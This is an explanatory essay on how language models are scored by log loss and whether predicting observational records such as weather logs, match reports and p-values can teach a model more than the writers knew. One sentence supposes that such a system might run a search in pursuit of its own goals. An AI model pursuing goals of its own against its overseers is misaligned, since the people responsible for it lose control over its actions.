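# Text that records events its author only observed, and what a language model needs in order to predict it

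## How a language model is scored on text about the world

Much written text reports things that its writer observed but did not decide. A meteorologist logs a thermometer reading, a sports reporter gives the final score, and a laboratory writes up the results of an experiment. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire most of their knowledge by predicting enormous amounts of text, including text of this kind. The meteorologist only had to read the thermometer, but a model has to predict the temperature before it appears in the text, with no thermometer to look at. How much the model must learn about weather, football or chemistry depends first on how training scores its predictions.

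### Tokens and pretraining

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *TokSuite* (2025) compares fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 tokens to more than 256,000. In English text, a token averages four to five characters, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025).

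Tokenizers also split numbers, and they do it in different ways. GPT-4's tokenizer divides digits into groups of three, so 1337 becomes "133" and "7". *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes how two open models split decimals. Qwen3 mostly splits them into single characters, while Olmo3 groups up to three digits together and makes the decimal point a separate token. A temperature of 12.4 is therefore four tokens for Qwen3 and three for Olmo3.

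The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable in that context. The next prediction uses the context with the actual token added, even if the model gave another token a higher probability.

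Pretraining is this procedure carried out over trillions of tokens. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of it for a family of open models. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and non-English text. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data were synthetic, or generated by other language models, so a large part of a modern training corpus has no human writer in the ordinary sense.

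### From predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues texts. Given a question, it may continue with four more, as in an exam paper. Further training turns it into an assistant. In the K2 Team's recipe, a middle stage keeps the prediction task but uses 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. Post-training then changes the task. The model acts in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more likely. A last round of training on demonstrations fills the remaining gaps.

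Pretraining uses far more tokens than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens for Olmo 3 and about 45 billion post-training tokens, a ratio of more than a hundred to one. If a model has learned anything about the world from logs and match reports, it most likely did so in pretraining, where the score depends only on the text.

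A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training text. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, it is December 2023. Researchers use later text when they want to be sure that a model is predicting and not recalling. Scheibner and colleagues included BBC news articles in their tests because the time stamps let them pick out articles that cannot have been in the training data. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, took web pages from a crawl of August 2026 and kept only those that mention a date between June and August. They warn that even a new page can quote old text.

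### Log loss

The loss in pretraining is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A model that gave the true token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, because 1/8 is (1/2)³. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 1/1000 gives a loss of about 10 bits. The loss has no upper limit, so a confident mistake adds much more loss than a spread of probabilities that reflects the model's uncertainty.

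The total penalty for a text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. Suppose the reading 12.4 is split into three tokens, and the model gives "12" a probability of 1/2, the decimal point a probability of nearly 1, and the final "4" a probability of 1/8. The penalties are 1, nearly 0 and 3 bits, for a total of about 4 bits. The model gave the whole reading a probability of about 1/16, and a single token with that probability would have the same penalty. Splitting a number into more or fewer tokens therefore does not in itself change the total.

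Log loss is also the number of bits that a code built on the model's predictions needs to store the text, so a model with a low log loss is a good compressor. Scheibner and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of English passages to estimate how much information a letter carries. They write that, decades later, training essentially optimises success at Shannon's guessing game.

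A language model's score depends only on the probability it gave to the token that appears, not on whether its guesses look realistic. Suppose that a weather station's April temperature readings are spread evenly over 64 values. A model that has learned only the seasonal range gives each value a probability of 1/64, so its log loss is 6 bits per reading. A better model uses the reading from an hour earlier to narrow the possibilities to eight equally likely values, so its log loss is 3 bits. If a judge who cannot see the log is shown one guess from each model, both guesses will be believable April temperatures. The judge cannot tell which model is better, even though their log losses differ by 3 bits on every reading.

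### The entropy floor

No model can remove all of the log loss. Suppose that even the best possible use of the preceding text leaves two readings, 12.4 and 12.5, equally likely. A perfect predictor gives each a probability of one half, so its log loss is 1 bit whichever reading appears. The entropy floor is the average log loss of the best possible predictor given the available context, which in this case is 1 bit.

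Suppose a model gives 12.4 a probability of 0.8 and the other value 0.2, when the two are equally likely. Its loss is 0.32 bits half the time and 2.32 bits the other half, an average of 1.32 bits. A model that gave the true probabilities would average 1 bit, the lowest expected loss possible. That 1 bit is irreducible, and the remaining 0.32 bits are reducible loss, which better predictions would remove.

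The split holds in general. Write X for the context, Y for the next token, *p* for the true probabilities and *q* for the model's. Then, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set it out,

L(*q*) = H(Y | X) + E[KL(*p* ‖ *q*)].

The left side is the model's average loss, and H(Y | X) is the entropy floor. The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits from using *q* when *p* is correct. It is zero only if the two agree. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the floor depends only on the task, so adding parameters or training data can shrink only the other term.

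For natural text nobody has the true probabilities, so nobody can read off the floor directly. Researchers estimate it from the way loss falls as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fit curves of the form

L(N) = E + A(N/10⁹)^(−η),

where N is the number of parameters, A and η are constants that the fit determines, and E is the level towards which the curve flattens out. For their sample of recent web text they put E, converted to bits, at about 0.46 per byte (roughly one character of English), with a range from 0.38 to 0.48. In one open model family, Delphi, a version with 447 million parameters pays 0.96 bits per byte on this text and a version with 9.7 billion pays 0.64. If the central estimate is right, the reducible part has gone from about 0.50 to 0.19 bits, and most of what the larger model still pays is floor. That is a substantial "if", and the paper itself names uncertainty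 about the floor as its main limitation. An average over web prose is in any case a poor guide to a column of thermometer readings, where the digits may be a good deal harder to predict than the letters of a sentence.

The lowest achievable loss also falls as the context grows. Scheibner and colleagues found that several models' loss per character kept declining slowly as the preceding text lengthened to about 10,000 characters. Part of the decline came from a growing share of tokens that the models could predict with near certainty. In a weather log, the equivalent would be giving the model a month of earlier readings instead of only the last two.

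The best possible predictor in the definition has unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The seed determines every digit, so a predictor with unlimited computation could in principle work out the seed and predict the digits very well. A predictor with a feasible amount of computation cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from coin tosses. The paper calls the unpredictability that remains for a limited observer time-bounded entropy, and this is the limit that matters for a real model. Chaotic systems such as the weather are an intermediate case, because a limited observer cannot predict their exact state far ahead but can still learn good probabilities for it.

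### A line from a weather station

Suppose that a station's log contains this line:

8 April, 14:00, 1009 hPa, 12.4 °C

The observer only had to read a dial to write "12.4", but a language model has to predict the reading. The date and hour add almost nothing to the model's loss, since they follow from the line above. Most of the loss comes from the temperature. If the final digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, that digit alone adds 3.3 bits. The earlier readings, the time of day, the season and the air pressure can all help the model predict the other digits, until only the unpredictable variation in the weather and the instrument is left. The observer used none of this information. Does the observer's skill limit what a model can learn from predicting the line?

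The question goes back to March 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that text is a projection of the world. That April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, published a post arguing that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. The question matters because, if the intelligence of human writers doesn't limit what a model can learn from prediction, it also doesn't limit what kind of system results. That system might even run a search in pursuit of its own goals.

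Sutskever made the remark in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the recording to the day after the launch of GPT-4. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he granted that such training may look on the surface like learning statistical correlations, but said that to compress them really well, the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He added that "this text is actually a projection of the world", and that the more accurate the prediction, the higher the resolution of what the network learns.

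His illustration was a detective novel in which the model has to predict the culprit's name on the last page, just as the detective is about to reveal it. The example makes the link between prediction and understanding vivid, but it is an odd fit for the claim about the world, because a novelist chooses the culprit, whereas nobody chooses what a thermometer shows. A reader who knows the author's habits might get the name right without following the clues.

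Sutskever went further in an interview that spring with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance. Sutskever disagreed, saying that predicting well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He was referring mostly to people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, from which a good enough model might extrapolate to a person more capable than any who exists. This argument is about modelling writers, but the air around the thermometer determined the reading in the weather log, so that case needs a different argument.

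The arithmetic of log loss supports part of what he said. If a regularity in the weather helps predict the next reading and a model's probabilities don't reflect it, the model's loss is higher than it needs to be, and training could reduce it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model, with limited size and data, learns the regularity.

By November 2025 Sutskever was more guarded. In a second interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and described pretraining data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". The 2023 version did not include the words "by people", which add the person who records the events. For a weather log, that person decides where the thermometer stands and which readings to write down.

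## What makes a text a record

A line in a weather log depends on both the state of the air and the observer's choices, and separating the two requires an exact definition.

A record is a text, or part of one, whose content comes from a process that the writer observed rather than computed or invented. This process is called the source process, and it may be the weather, a football match or an experiment. The reporting channel is the set of steps between the source process and a model's training text: measuring, choosing what to write down, rounding, wording, publishing and collecting.

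In many other texts, the author produces the content instead of observing it. A pupil who writes 391 after "17 × 23 =" has computed the answer, a mathematician works out a proof, a chess player chooses a move, and a novelist invents a murder. A critic who calls a film dull has watched it, but dullness is the critic's judgment, and another critic might have called the film gripping. Yudkowsky's April 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, mentions a list of numbers with their prime factors, which somebody computed, and a rap battle, which somebody made up. It also mentions results sections of science papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day, which are both records.

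### Changing the event and keeping the writer

The parts of a text that are record are the tokens that would have been different if the event, such as a match or the weather, had gone differently while the writer's habits, house style, instruments and eyesight stayed the same. The rest of the tokens come from the writer.

Philosophers have used a similar test to explain why photographs make better evidence than paintings. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, discuss Kendall Walton's view that a photograph depends on its scene independently of anyone's beliefs. If the person in the photograph had been smiling instead of frowning, the picture would look different, whatever the photographer thought. A realistic painting may also depend on its scene, but only through the painter's mind. Cavedon-Taylor (2021), in *Arrangement and Timing*, gives the example of someone hallucinating,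 whose photograph would show what was in front of the lens but whose painting would show the hallucination.

By this comparison, a thermometer wired to a printer would be closer to a photograph, but most written records are closer to paintings, because an observer who hallucinates a reading of 30 °C will write 30 °C. The test for a record therefore requires only that the text depend on the event, and it assumes that the observer can see the dial.

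Cohen and Meskin also borrow a thermometer example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. The reading carries information about the room where the thermometer hangs, because a different temperature there would have produced a different reading. It carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, unless something links the two temperatures. In the same way, a text is a record of a particular process. The entry "12.4" records the air temperature at the station. It records the temperature in the next valley only to the extent that the two rise and fall together. Cohen and Meskin allow that a process that normally carries information can fail in a single case, so an entry made by misreading the dial is still part of the record, as an error.

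The writer does cause the text to exist. Cavedon-Taylor uses another of Dretske's ideas to distinguish two necessary causes of a photograph. The photographer triggers the picture by pressing the shutter, and the cathedral in front of the lens gives it its structure. Similarly, the observer's decision to look at 14:00 triggers the entry but doesn't determine its digits. An experimenter is more like a photographer who arranges the scene first, because the experimenter sets up the conditions and then has to wait for the result.

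### One line of a match report

Suppose a newspaper prints this line:

United 2, City 1 (34', 60', 78')

If City had equalised in the 88th minute, the same reporter would have written "United 2, City 2 (34', 60', 78', 88')". If the first goal had come a minute later, the reporter would have written "35" instead of "34". Comparing possible matches in this way shows which parts of the line depend on what happened in the match.

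| Part of the line | What settles it |
|---|---|
| "United" and "City" | The fixture list, before kick-off |
| Commas, brackets, minute marks, order of the teams | House style |
| "2" and "1" | The match |
| "34", "60" and "78" | The match, to the nearest minute |
| Three times in the brackets, and not two or four | The score, which is already in the line |
| Earliest goal first | House style |

House style affects how hard the outcome is to predict. Suppose the three goals fall in different minutes of a ninety-minute match, and every combination of minutes is equally likely. There are 117,480 combinations, so the times add 16.8 bits to the log loss of even a perfect predictor. Listing the goals in random order would add another 2.6 bits of uncertainty unrelated to the match itself.

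The line contains almost no wording in the ordinary sense. The verb in a headline such as "United edge City" depends on both the match and the reporter. Nobody would write "edge" after a 5–0 win, but after a 2–1 win another reporter might have written "beat".

Researchers who build programs to write match reports from tables of statistics have long used a similar division. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) divides the task into what to say and how to say it. Before writing each token, the program in *Learning to Select, Track, and Generate for Data-to-Text* (2019) decides whether to refer to the table, and if so, it takes the token from an entry there.

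Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning Semantic Correspondences with Less Supervision*, wrote the division down as a probability model:

P(report | table) = P(entries | table) × P(fields | entries) × P(words | entries, fields, table).

The table holds the facts, the entries are the rows the writer mentions, and the fields are the details chosen from each row. The first two factors on the right describe selection, and the last describes wording, including how many words each field gets. Writers can be very selective. In the American football recaps, they mentioned 70 percent of the scoring rows and 1 percent of the punting rows. The model also needs an empty entry for phrases such as "it was just that type of game", which refer to nothing in the table.

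### Hard cases

A rounded temperature is still a record, even though rounding is a calculation, because the air supplies the number being rounded and a large enough change in the air changes the result. Herzmann (2024) explains in *Wagering on ASOS Temperatures* that the official daily highs and lows at American airports are two-minute averages in whole degrees Fahrenheit. These figures are coarse records: warming the air by a tenth of a degree usually leaves them unchanged, but warming it by two degrees changes them. Some websites get the temperature in whole degrees Celsius and convert it back to Fahrenheit, which adds errors. For example, 71 °F becomes 22 °C and then 72 °F, so a model that predicts the website's text has to predict 72.

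Whether a p-value passes the test depends on the text before it. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data if there were no real effect, so a different experimental outcome would have given a different p-value. In an abstract that gives the p-value alone, its digits therefore carry the result. But articles usually print it after a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data went into the statistic, and together these determine it. In an example from *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (Etemady and Roettger, 2025), a statistic of 3.88 yields a p-value of 0.053. A predictor that has read the earlier numbers needs only arithmetic to get the p-value, and no further knowledge of the experiment. The world's share of a token is therefore only what the preceding text leaves open.

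Arithmetic is not quite enough to predict every reported p-value, because some don't match the numbers beside them. To predict those, a model would also have to know something about how researchers make mistakes. Etemady and Roettger checked 82,991 p-values and found mismatches in 12.6 percent. In 1.5 percent of cases the mismatch moved the result across the threshold for statistical significance, and about two thirds of those errors made a non-significant result appear significant.

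Fabricated data look like a record but fail the test, because they don't depend on the events they claim to report. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspicious research data, examined an experiment in which drivers reported their cars' mileage on two occasions. The distances driven between the two reports were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, as if a spreadsheet's random-number function had generated them. The second set of readings also lacked the round numbers that people tend to give when they estimate. If the function did produce the distances, the second readings would have been the same had the drivers driven twice as far. Each second reading would then add 15.6 bits to the loss of a predictor given the first reading, and no knowledge of how people drive could reduce this.

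According to a passage from Data Colada in *A Scandal in Tedhemia* (2021), somebody copied many of the readings in the first set and added a random number of miles, up to 1,000, to each copy. The copies still depend on real odometers, so they are a noisy record of cars other than the ones they are listed under.

The writer of a server log is the logging program, and we can apply the same test by keeping the program fixed, changing the request that reaches the server, and seeing which characters change. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model whose whole task is to predict this kind of text, including terminal output and the responses of software tools. The model receives the earlier exchanges and an AI agent's latest action, and it is trained to predict the environment's actual reply. The training data therefore separates actions from replies, which is rare in text from the web.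 Replies differ in how much they depend on information the model doesn't have. A command that lists the files in a folder returns names that may depend on something outside the model's context, while a command that adds two numbers returns a sum that can be computed from the command itself.

A printed weather forecast is a record of the forecaster's figures, not of the weather it describes. If tomorrow turns out colder than expected, today's newspaper stays the same. The forecaster computed tomorrow's low from measurements that already existed, but whoever turns the figures into sentences only has to look at them. Liang and colleagues used such texts for 3,753 American cities. What they call the state of the world is a set of forecast figures, so they could study the last step of the channel, from figures to sentences, by itself. In the sentences, wind speeds tended to be rounded to multiples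 of five, and lows tended to be slightly below the figure in the data.

The same reasoning applies to a share price. Traders work out what they are willing to pay, and their trades set the price, which is why economists can treat prices as pooled forecasts. A reporter who copies the closing price does none of that work. The report is therefore still a record, because the definition depends only on whether the writer did the computing.

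The written score of a chess game can change from part record to all record during the game. *Article 8* of the international chess federation's (FIDE's) rules requires players to write down their own moves and their opponent's, so only the opponent's moves on a player's sheet are record. If both players run so short of time that they may stop writing, the arbiter or an assistant should try to keep score, and every move on that sheet is record. The notation is the same in both cases, and a predictor that sees only the moves has the same task whoever wrote them down. The label "record" therefore describes where a text came from, not how hard it is to predict.

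The moves on the score sheet only record the game, but the result written at the bottom can determine the official result. Once both players sign it, it stands under FIDE's rules even if it is incorrect, unless the arbiter decides otherwise.

### A matter of degree

In nearly all these cases, the answer differs from one part of the text to the next, and a single token often depends on both the event and the writer. Parts of a text can therefore be records to different degrees, so it makes little sense to sort whole documents into records and other texts.

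Log loss gives the degrees a unit. Let X and Y again be the preceding text and the next token, and write W for the course that the source process took. The entropy floor then splits into two parts:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; W | X) + H(Y | X, W).

The first term on the right, the mutual information, measures the world's share, which is the number of bits by which knowing W would lower the floor. The last term is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows exactly what happened, which comes from the writer and the reporting channel. Someone who has seen the thermometer can predict "12.4" almost perfectly, so nearly all the bits in that reading belong to the world's share. If the verb in a football headline averages 5 bits for a reader who doesn't know the score and 3 bits for one who does, the world's share is 2 bits. For a p-value that appears after its test statistic, the world's share is close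 to zero.

The formula measures association, but the test is about cause and effect, so the two can give different results. For example, the word "July" at the top of a page is associated with warm weather, but a cold spell wouldn't have changed the word.

*Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) helps show how much of an ordinary report is record. It compares journalists' summaries of professional basketball games with the box score, the table of statistics for each game. Wang could trace only about 60 percent of the content to the table, and sorted the untraceable statements in 30 summaries by hand. About 44 percent of these statements concerned history, such as a team's recent run of wins, and 21 percent concerned the schedule. Another 15 percent described moments in the game that the table leaves out, 6 percent added up the figures of several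 players, and 15 percent were inferences, such as that one player had carried the team.

Only this last group rests mainly on the journalist's judgement. Most of the others report other events or follow from them by simple arithmetic, so the share that depends on the world is higher than the 60 percent that depends on one particular table. The sample is small and basketball writing is unusually full of numbers, so the figure is a poor guide to news in general.

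### The camera account

A model is trained only on the text that the reporting channel produces, with no direct access to the source process. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this channel to a camera.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, imagines a model that predicts what a security camera will show in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the image stays the same. The owner therefore can't learn from a prediction of the image whether the diamond is still there.

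Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean any operation that maps the world to data. A language model's camera is the process by which events in the world lead people to put things on the internet, which are then scraped, filtered and tokenized. Fiction and opinion reach the training data the same way records do. The model has no access to anything this process leaves out.

They argue that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera. The camera determines how an event will look in the data, and parts of the world that the data doesn't show now may still affect it later. In a weather log, for example, knowledge of the weather alone is not enough. Suppose the readings have been close to 12 °C all morning and the next entry is 21.4. Given the earlier readings, a true temperature of 21.4 has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a true temperature of 12.4 has a probability of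 1 in 8. The observer swaps the first two digits once in every 1,000 readings, so the probability that the temperature was 12.4 and the observer wrote 21.4 is 1 in 8,000. That makes a slip about twelve times as likely as a true temperature of 21.4. A predictor that modeled only the weather would predict that the following entry will be near 21, while one that also modeled the observer would predict that it will be near 12.

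Hubinger and colleagues use the term "back inference" for reasoning from observations to the hidden states of the world that probably produced them, and from those states to the next observation. They offer it as a way to think about predictors, and it does not specify what computation a trained network carries out.

Other researchers have described text in similar terms. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), a speaker produces sentences with probabilities that depend on a world *w*, a hidden variable that never appears in the training data. But this "world" includes the speaker's point of view, with examples such as a Viking hero and a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. It therefore combines the writer and the event in one variable, while the test for a record treats them separately. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) is closer to the camera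 account because it hypothesizes that tokens are noisy, partial observations of processes in the world.

The camera account is compatible with a language model that simulates only part of the world. Hubinger and colleagues expect diminishing returns from simulating more of it, because most facts about the world improve very few predictions. A fact that saves one bit on each of a thousand tokens lowers the average loss over a 15-trillion-token corpus by less than a ten-billionth of a bit. They therefore expect the model to represent distant or less causally connected parts of the world in less detail than the immediate surroundings of the people who produce text.

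This is a conjecture, presented without measurements, and it fits some texts better than others. The writer's surroundings matter a great deal for a diary or a conversation. For a weather log, the room where the observer sits is almost irrelevant, while a cold front 300 kilometres away may determine tomorrow's entries. For records, distance therefore has to mean causal distance from the source process.

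### Observations and facts

The camera also limits what a user can ask of a predictor. Prompting a language model conditions it on some text, so the model continues as if that text had appeared in its data. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. A user can condition on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being in the vault.

Likewise, a prompt that begins "United 2, City 1" does not establish that United won. The line could come from a real match report, a short story or a pundit's prediction, or it could contain a typing error, and the model has to weigh these explanations. More observations can make one explanation more likely. To rule out a hoax, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on the same document being online on several days, with reports from reliable outlets that confirm it. They also suggest training on text with its date and web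 address attached. But a date or an address is itself an observation, and someone may have faked it.

A future date in a prompt raises the same difficulty. The text might come from that year, or someone might have written it earlier and made up the date. When Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, to judge newspaper articles, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The pattern was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. The researchers treat this evidence as preliminary, and current models may well behave differently.

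The probability that a model gives to a sentence can differ from the probability of the event it describes. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that, in ordinary language modelling, the two match only if the training text consists solely of faithful reports and each outcome appears as often as it happens. Real text rarely meets that condition, partly because people write about some events far more than others. If newspapers covered every United victory and only half of the defeats, a model could predict their text perfectly and still overestimate how often the team wins.

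## Whether the writer's skill limits what prediction can teach

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to rebut the view that a language model can learn only what the writers of its training text knew. Many people have held this view. A commenter on the post recalls skilled Google engineers who thought that even a very large network would stop at human intelligence, because human intelligence produced the internet. If the view were right, a model could learn little more from weather logs than their format, because the observer at the weather station can write "12.4" without knowing why the air is at that temperature. Some of Yudkowsky's best examples against the view are also records.

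Applied to records, his argument has five steps:

1. A model's loss depends on the outcome in the text, such as the 12.4 in the log.
2. That outcome came from a process that the writer observed and did not compute.
3. A model that can anticipate the outcome only as well as the writer could therefore still has loss to remove.
4. To remove it, the model needs better inferences about the process.
5. Training finds those inferences.

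Nobody disputes how log loss works, or that observers don't compute the weather. The disagreements are about what follows from these facts.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors are treating a new disease that none of them understands. A patient who farms bats comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and a doctor writes this down. The doctor only has to observe the fever to record it, but a model has to predict the word "fever" from the text that comes before it.

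Suppose half of the patients farm bats, and 90 percent of the bat farmers get a fever, compared with 10 percent of the others. A doctor who hasn't noticed the link expects a fever half of the time, and a model that predicts the same way has a loss of 1 bit per patient. A model that has learned the link from thousands of case histories has an average loss of 0.47 bits. Perhaps no doctor has noticed the link, because each has seen only a few patients.

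The post also suggests that a network will at some point build a theory of the disease and predict which medicine will help. The arithmetic doesn't establish this, because a model can save the 0.53 bits by learning a correlation between bats and fevers without representing a virus.

### Records and reversed computations

Yudkowsky's examples include records such as results sections and news stories, but also computed text that is hard to predict for a different reason. One example lists the product of two prime numbers before the primes themselves, and another gives a hash before its plaintext. A hash is a short string that a program computes by thoroughly scrambling a text, called the plaintext. Computing the hash is quick, but for a good hash function, nobody knows a way to recover the plaintext that is much faster than guessing.

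Text containing products and hashes is hard to predict because of the order in which they appear. The writer multiplies the primes to get the product, but the predictor sees the product first and has to work out the primes.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use a prompt that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A simple program can produce any number of true sentences like this by choosing the primes first, multiplying them and printing the product before the factors. A language model must factor the number to complete the sentence. Cao and Vempala prove that it will fail once the numbers are large enough, if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume.

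Real networks fail to factor even products of quite small primes. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, trained two copies of a network on 100 million random multiplications of primes below 100,000. One copy read each line forwards, with the factors first, and the other read it backwards, with the product first. The product determines both factors, so a perfect predictor would have zero loss on them after reading the product. The backward copy's loss on the larger factor was 12.1 bits, less than one bit better than if it had ignored the product. Once it had also read the larger factor, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, so it had learned to divide but not to factor.

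Reading direction matters much less in ordinary prose. Networks of the same size, about 400 million parameters, had 0.8 percent higher loss in English and 2.7 percent higher loss in French when they read the text backwards. The gap widened with longer contexts and larger networks but remained far smaller than the gap for primes. Either prose contains few steps that are easy in one direction and nearly impossible in the other, or networks of this size gain little from them.

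The lists of primes and hashes are counterexamples to the general claim that a predictor needs only as much ability as the writer. They show little about what a model will learn, because no feasible model learns anything useful from them when the numbers are large enough. By contrast, a model predicting a weather log can use the earlier readings to make up for some of the information that the observer has and it lacks.

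### Matching the writer and reaching the lowest loss

A weather observer keeps a temperature log by reading a thermometer, a skill that is no use to a model without one. Predicting the temperature in advance is a separate skill, which the observer doesn't need to keep the log.

Suppose the observer can narrow the next reading to eight equally likely values, and the best possible predictor could narrow it to two. A model that predicts only as well as the observer could still lower its loss by 2 bits per reading.

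This works only for records of processes that are more predictable than their writers can tell. The weather is surely one, since forecasters with computers do better than a person looking out of the window. A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 is not. It has 13,983,816 equally likely results, so any predictor's loss on the reported numbers averages at least 23.7 bits. Nobody can predict the draw better than the journalist who reports it, so a model that matches the journalist can't improve any further.

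Paul Christiano doubts that a model's distance from the lowest possible loss matters much. Yudkowsky had called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of a model such as GPT-4 is harder than being a human. In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano agreed that a perfect score would be much harder, but replied that no model is anywhere near one. He added that GPT-4's actual loss is probably much easier to reach than human-level performance on the tasks humans face.

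He illustrated this with a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is still unimpressive, because random play would do as well.

The same holds under log loss. A predictor that ignores the encrypted message gives each of the three moves a probability of 1/3 and has a loss of 1.58 bits, while one that breaks the code has a loss of zero. A predictor with a realistic amount of computation can't reach a loss in between, so training has no partial progress to reinforce.

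Unlike the encrypted game, most records let a model improve in small steps. A model of the weather log can learn the season first, then the time of day, then the effect of the previous reading, and each of these lowers its loss. It can keep improving this way even if the lowest possible loss is hard to reach. Nothing about the loss changes when the model becomes as good as the observer at predicting the weather, because the observer's guesses don't appear in the log.

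One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* defends the post, arguing that the prediction task keeps rewarding better abilities after a model reaches the human level. Another reviewer accepts Yudkowsky's claim in the comments that being a human is not enough to solve GPT's task. But this reviewer rejects the stronger claim that the task is harder than being a human, because people also have tasks at which they could always do better.

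Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, similarly objects that part of what a brain does is predict its sensory inputs, and that this task has no upper limit either. He mentions a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs particle, which required a human brain to predict the combined results of enormous numbers of particle collisions, as processed by detectors and computers. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* also describes people as predictors of their next sensory input. If this is right, humans and language models differ in their data and resources, and comparing the difficulty of their tasks in the abstract is not very informative. The claim about records doesn't depend on that abstract comparison, because it is about a model and the particular person who wrote down the temperature.

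### Inferring the process or copying people's reasoning

A model may get better at predicting records without working out for itself how the world behaves. Christiano asks whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting it. In the second case, the model has learned to copy the steps of people's reasoning, which lead it to correct conclusions for the same reasons they lead people to them.

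He proposes giving a model a news story about a strike and comparing two ways of forecasting how the strike will end. One is to ask the model directly. The other is to have it continue a text in which a person thinks through the question step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, an important part of the model's ability comes from imitating human reasoning.

Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A direct forecast can draw on a model's tacit knowledge of news stories, which people lack, but he thought step-by-step reasoning was the most useful way to apply models to most economically important tasks. He thought a sufficiently capable model would eventually not need the human steps, except as a little extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so experiments have to settle which method works better. Researchers have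 since tested models on the results of experiments and on news events, but a correct forecast doesn't by itself show whether the model predicted the outcome directly or reasoned step by step.

A bare column of temperatures contains no reasoning for a model to copy. But the training text also includes meteorology textbooks, and a model might predict the log by applying what it learned from them. Its skill would then depend on what meteorologists know rather than on what the observer knows, and would already exceed the observer's. Training on the log would still reward the model for finding a regularity that no meteorologist had described, but no text would show it how to find one.

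People's abilities limit some records more directly. Another commenter on the post, titotal, imagines a model trained only on chess games between humans. It would use its capacity to predict the moves that a player like Magnus Carlsen would make, including mistakes, and the chess program Stockfish would easily beat it. The chess ability of the arbiter who writes down the moves is irrelevant, but the players are the source process, so the model that best predicts their moves gets the lowest loss. Weather records don't have this limit, because human skill doesn't produce the weather.

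### Whether text contains only people's concepts

Another objection is that better text prediction improves a model's picture of people, not of the world. William Benzon, who writes about language and cognition, raised it in 2024 in response to Sutskever's claim that predicting the next token well means understanding the underlying reality. According to Benzon, Sutskever confuses the structure of the world with the structure of the ideas in writers' minds. Text comes from an interaction between the two. A model may approximate people's ideas, but Benzon thinks it can do no more, because it has no access to the world itself.

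Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, took a similar position in his interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argued that language models can predict what a person would say, but "they don't have the ability to predict what will happen."

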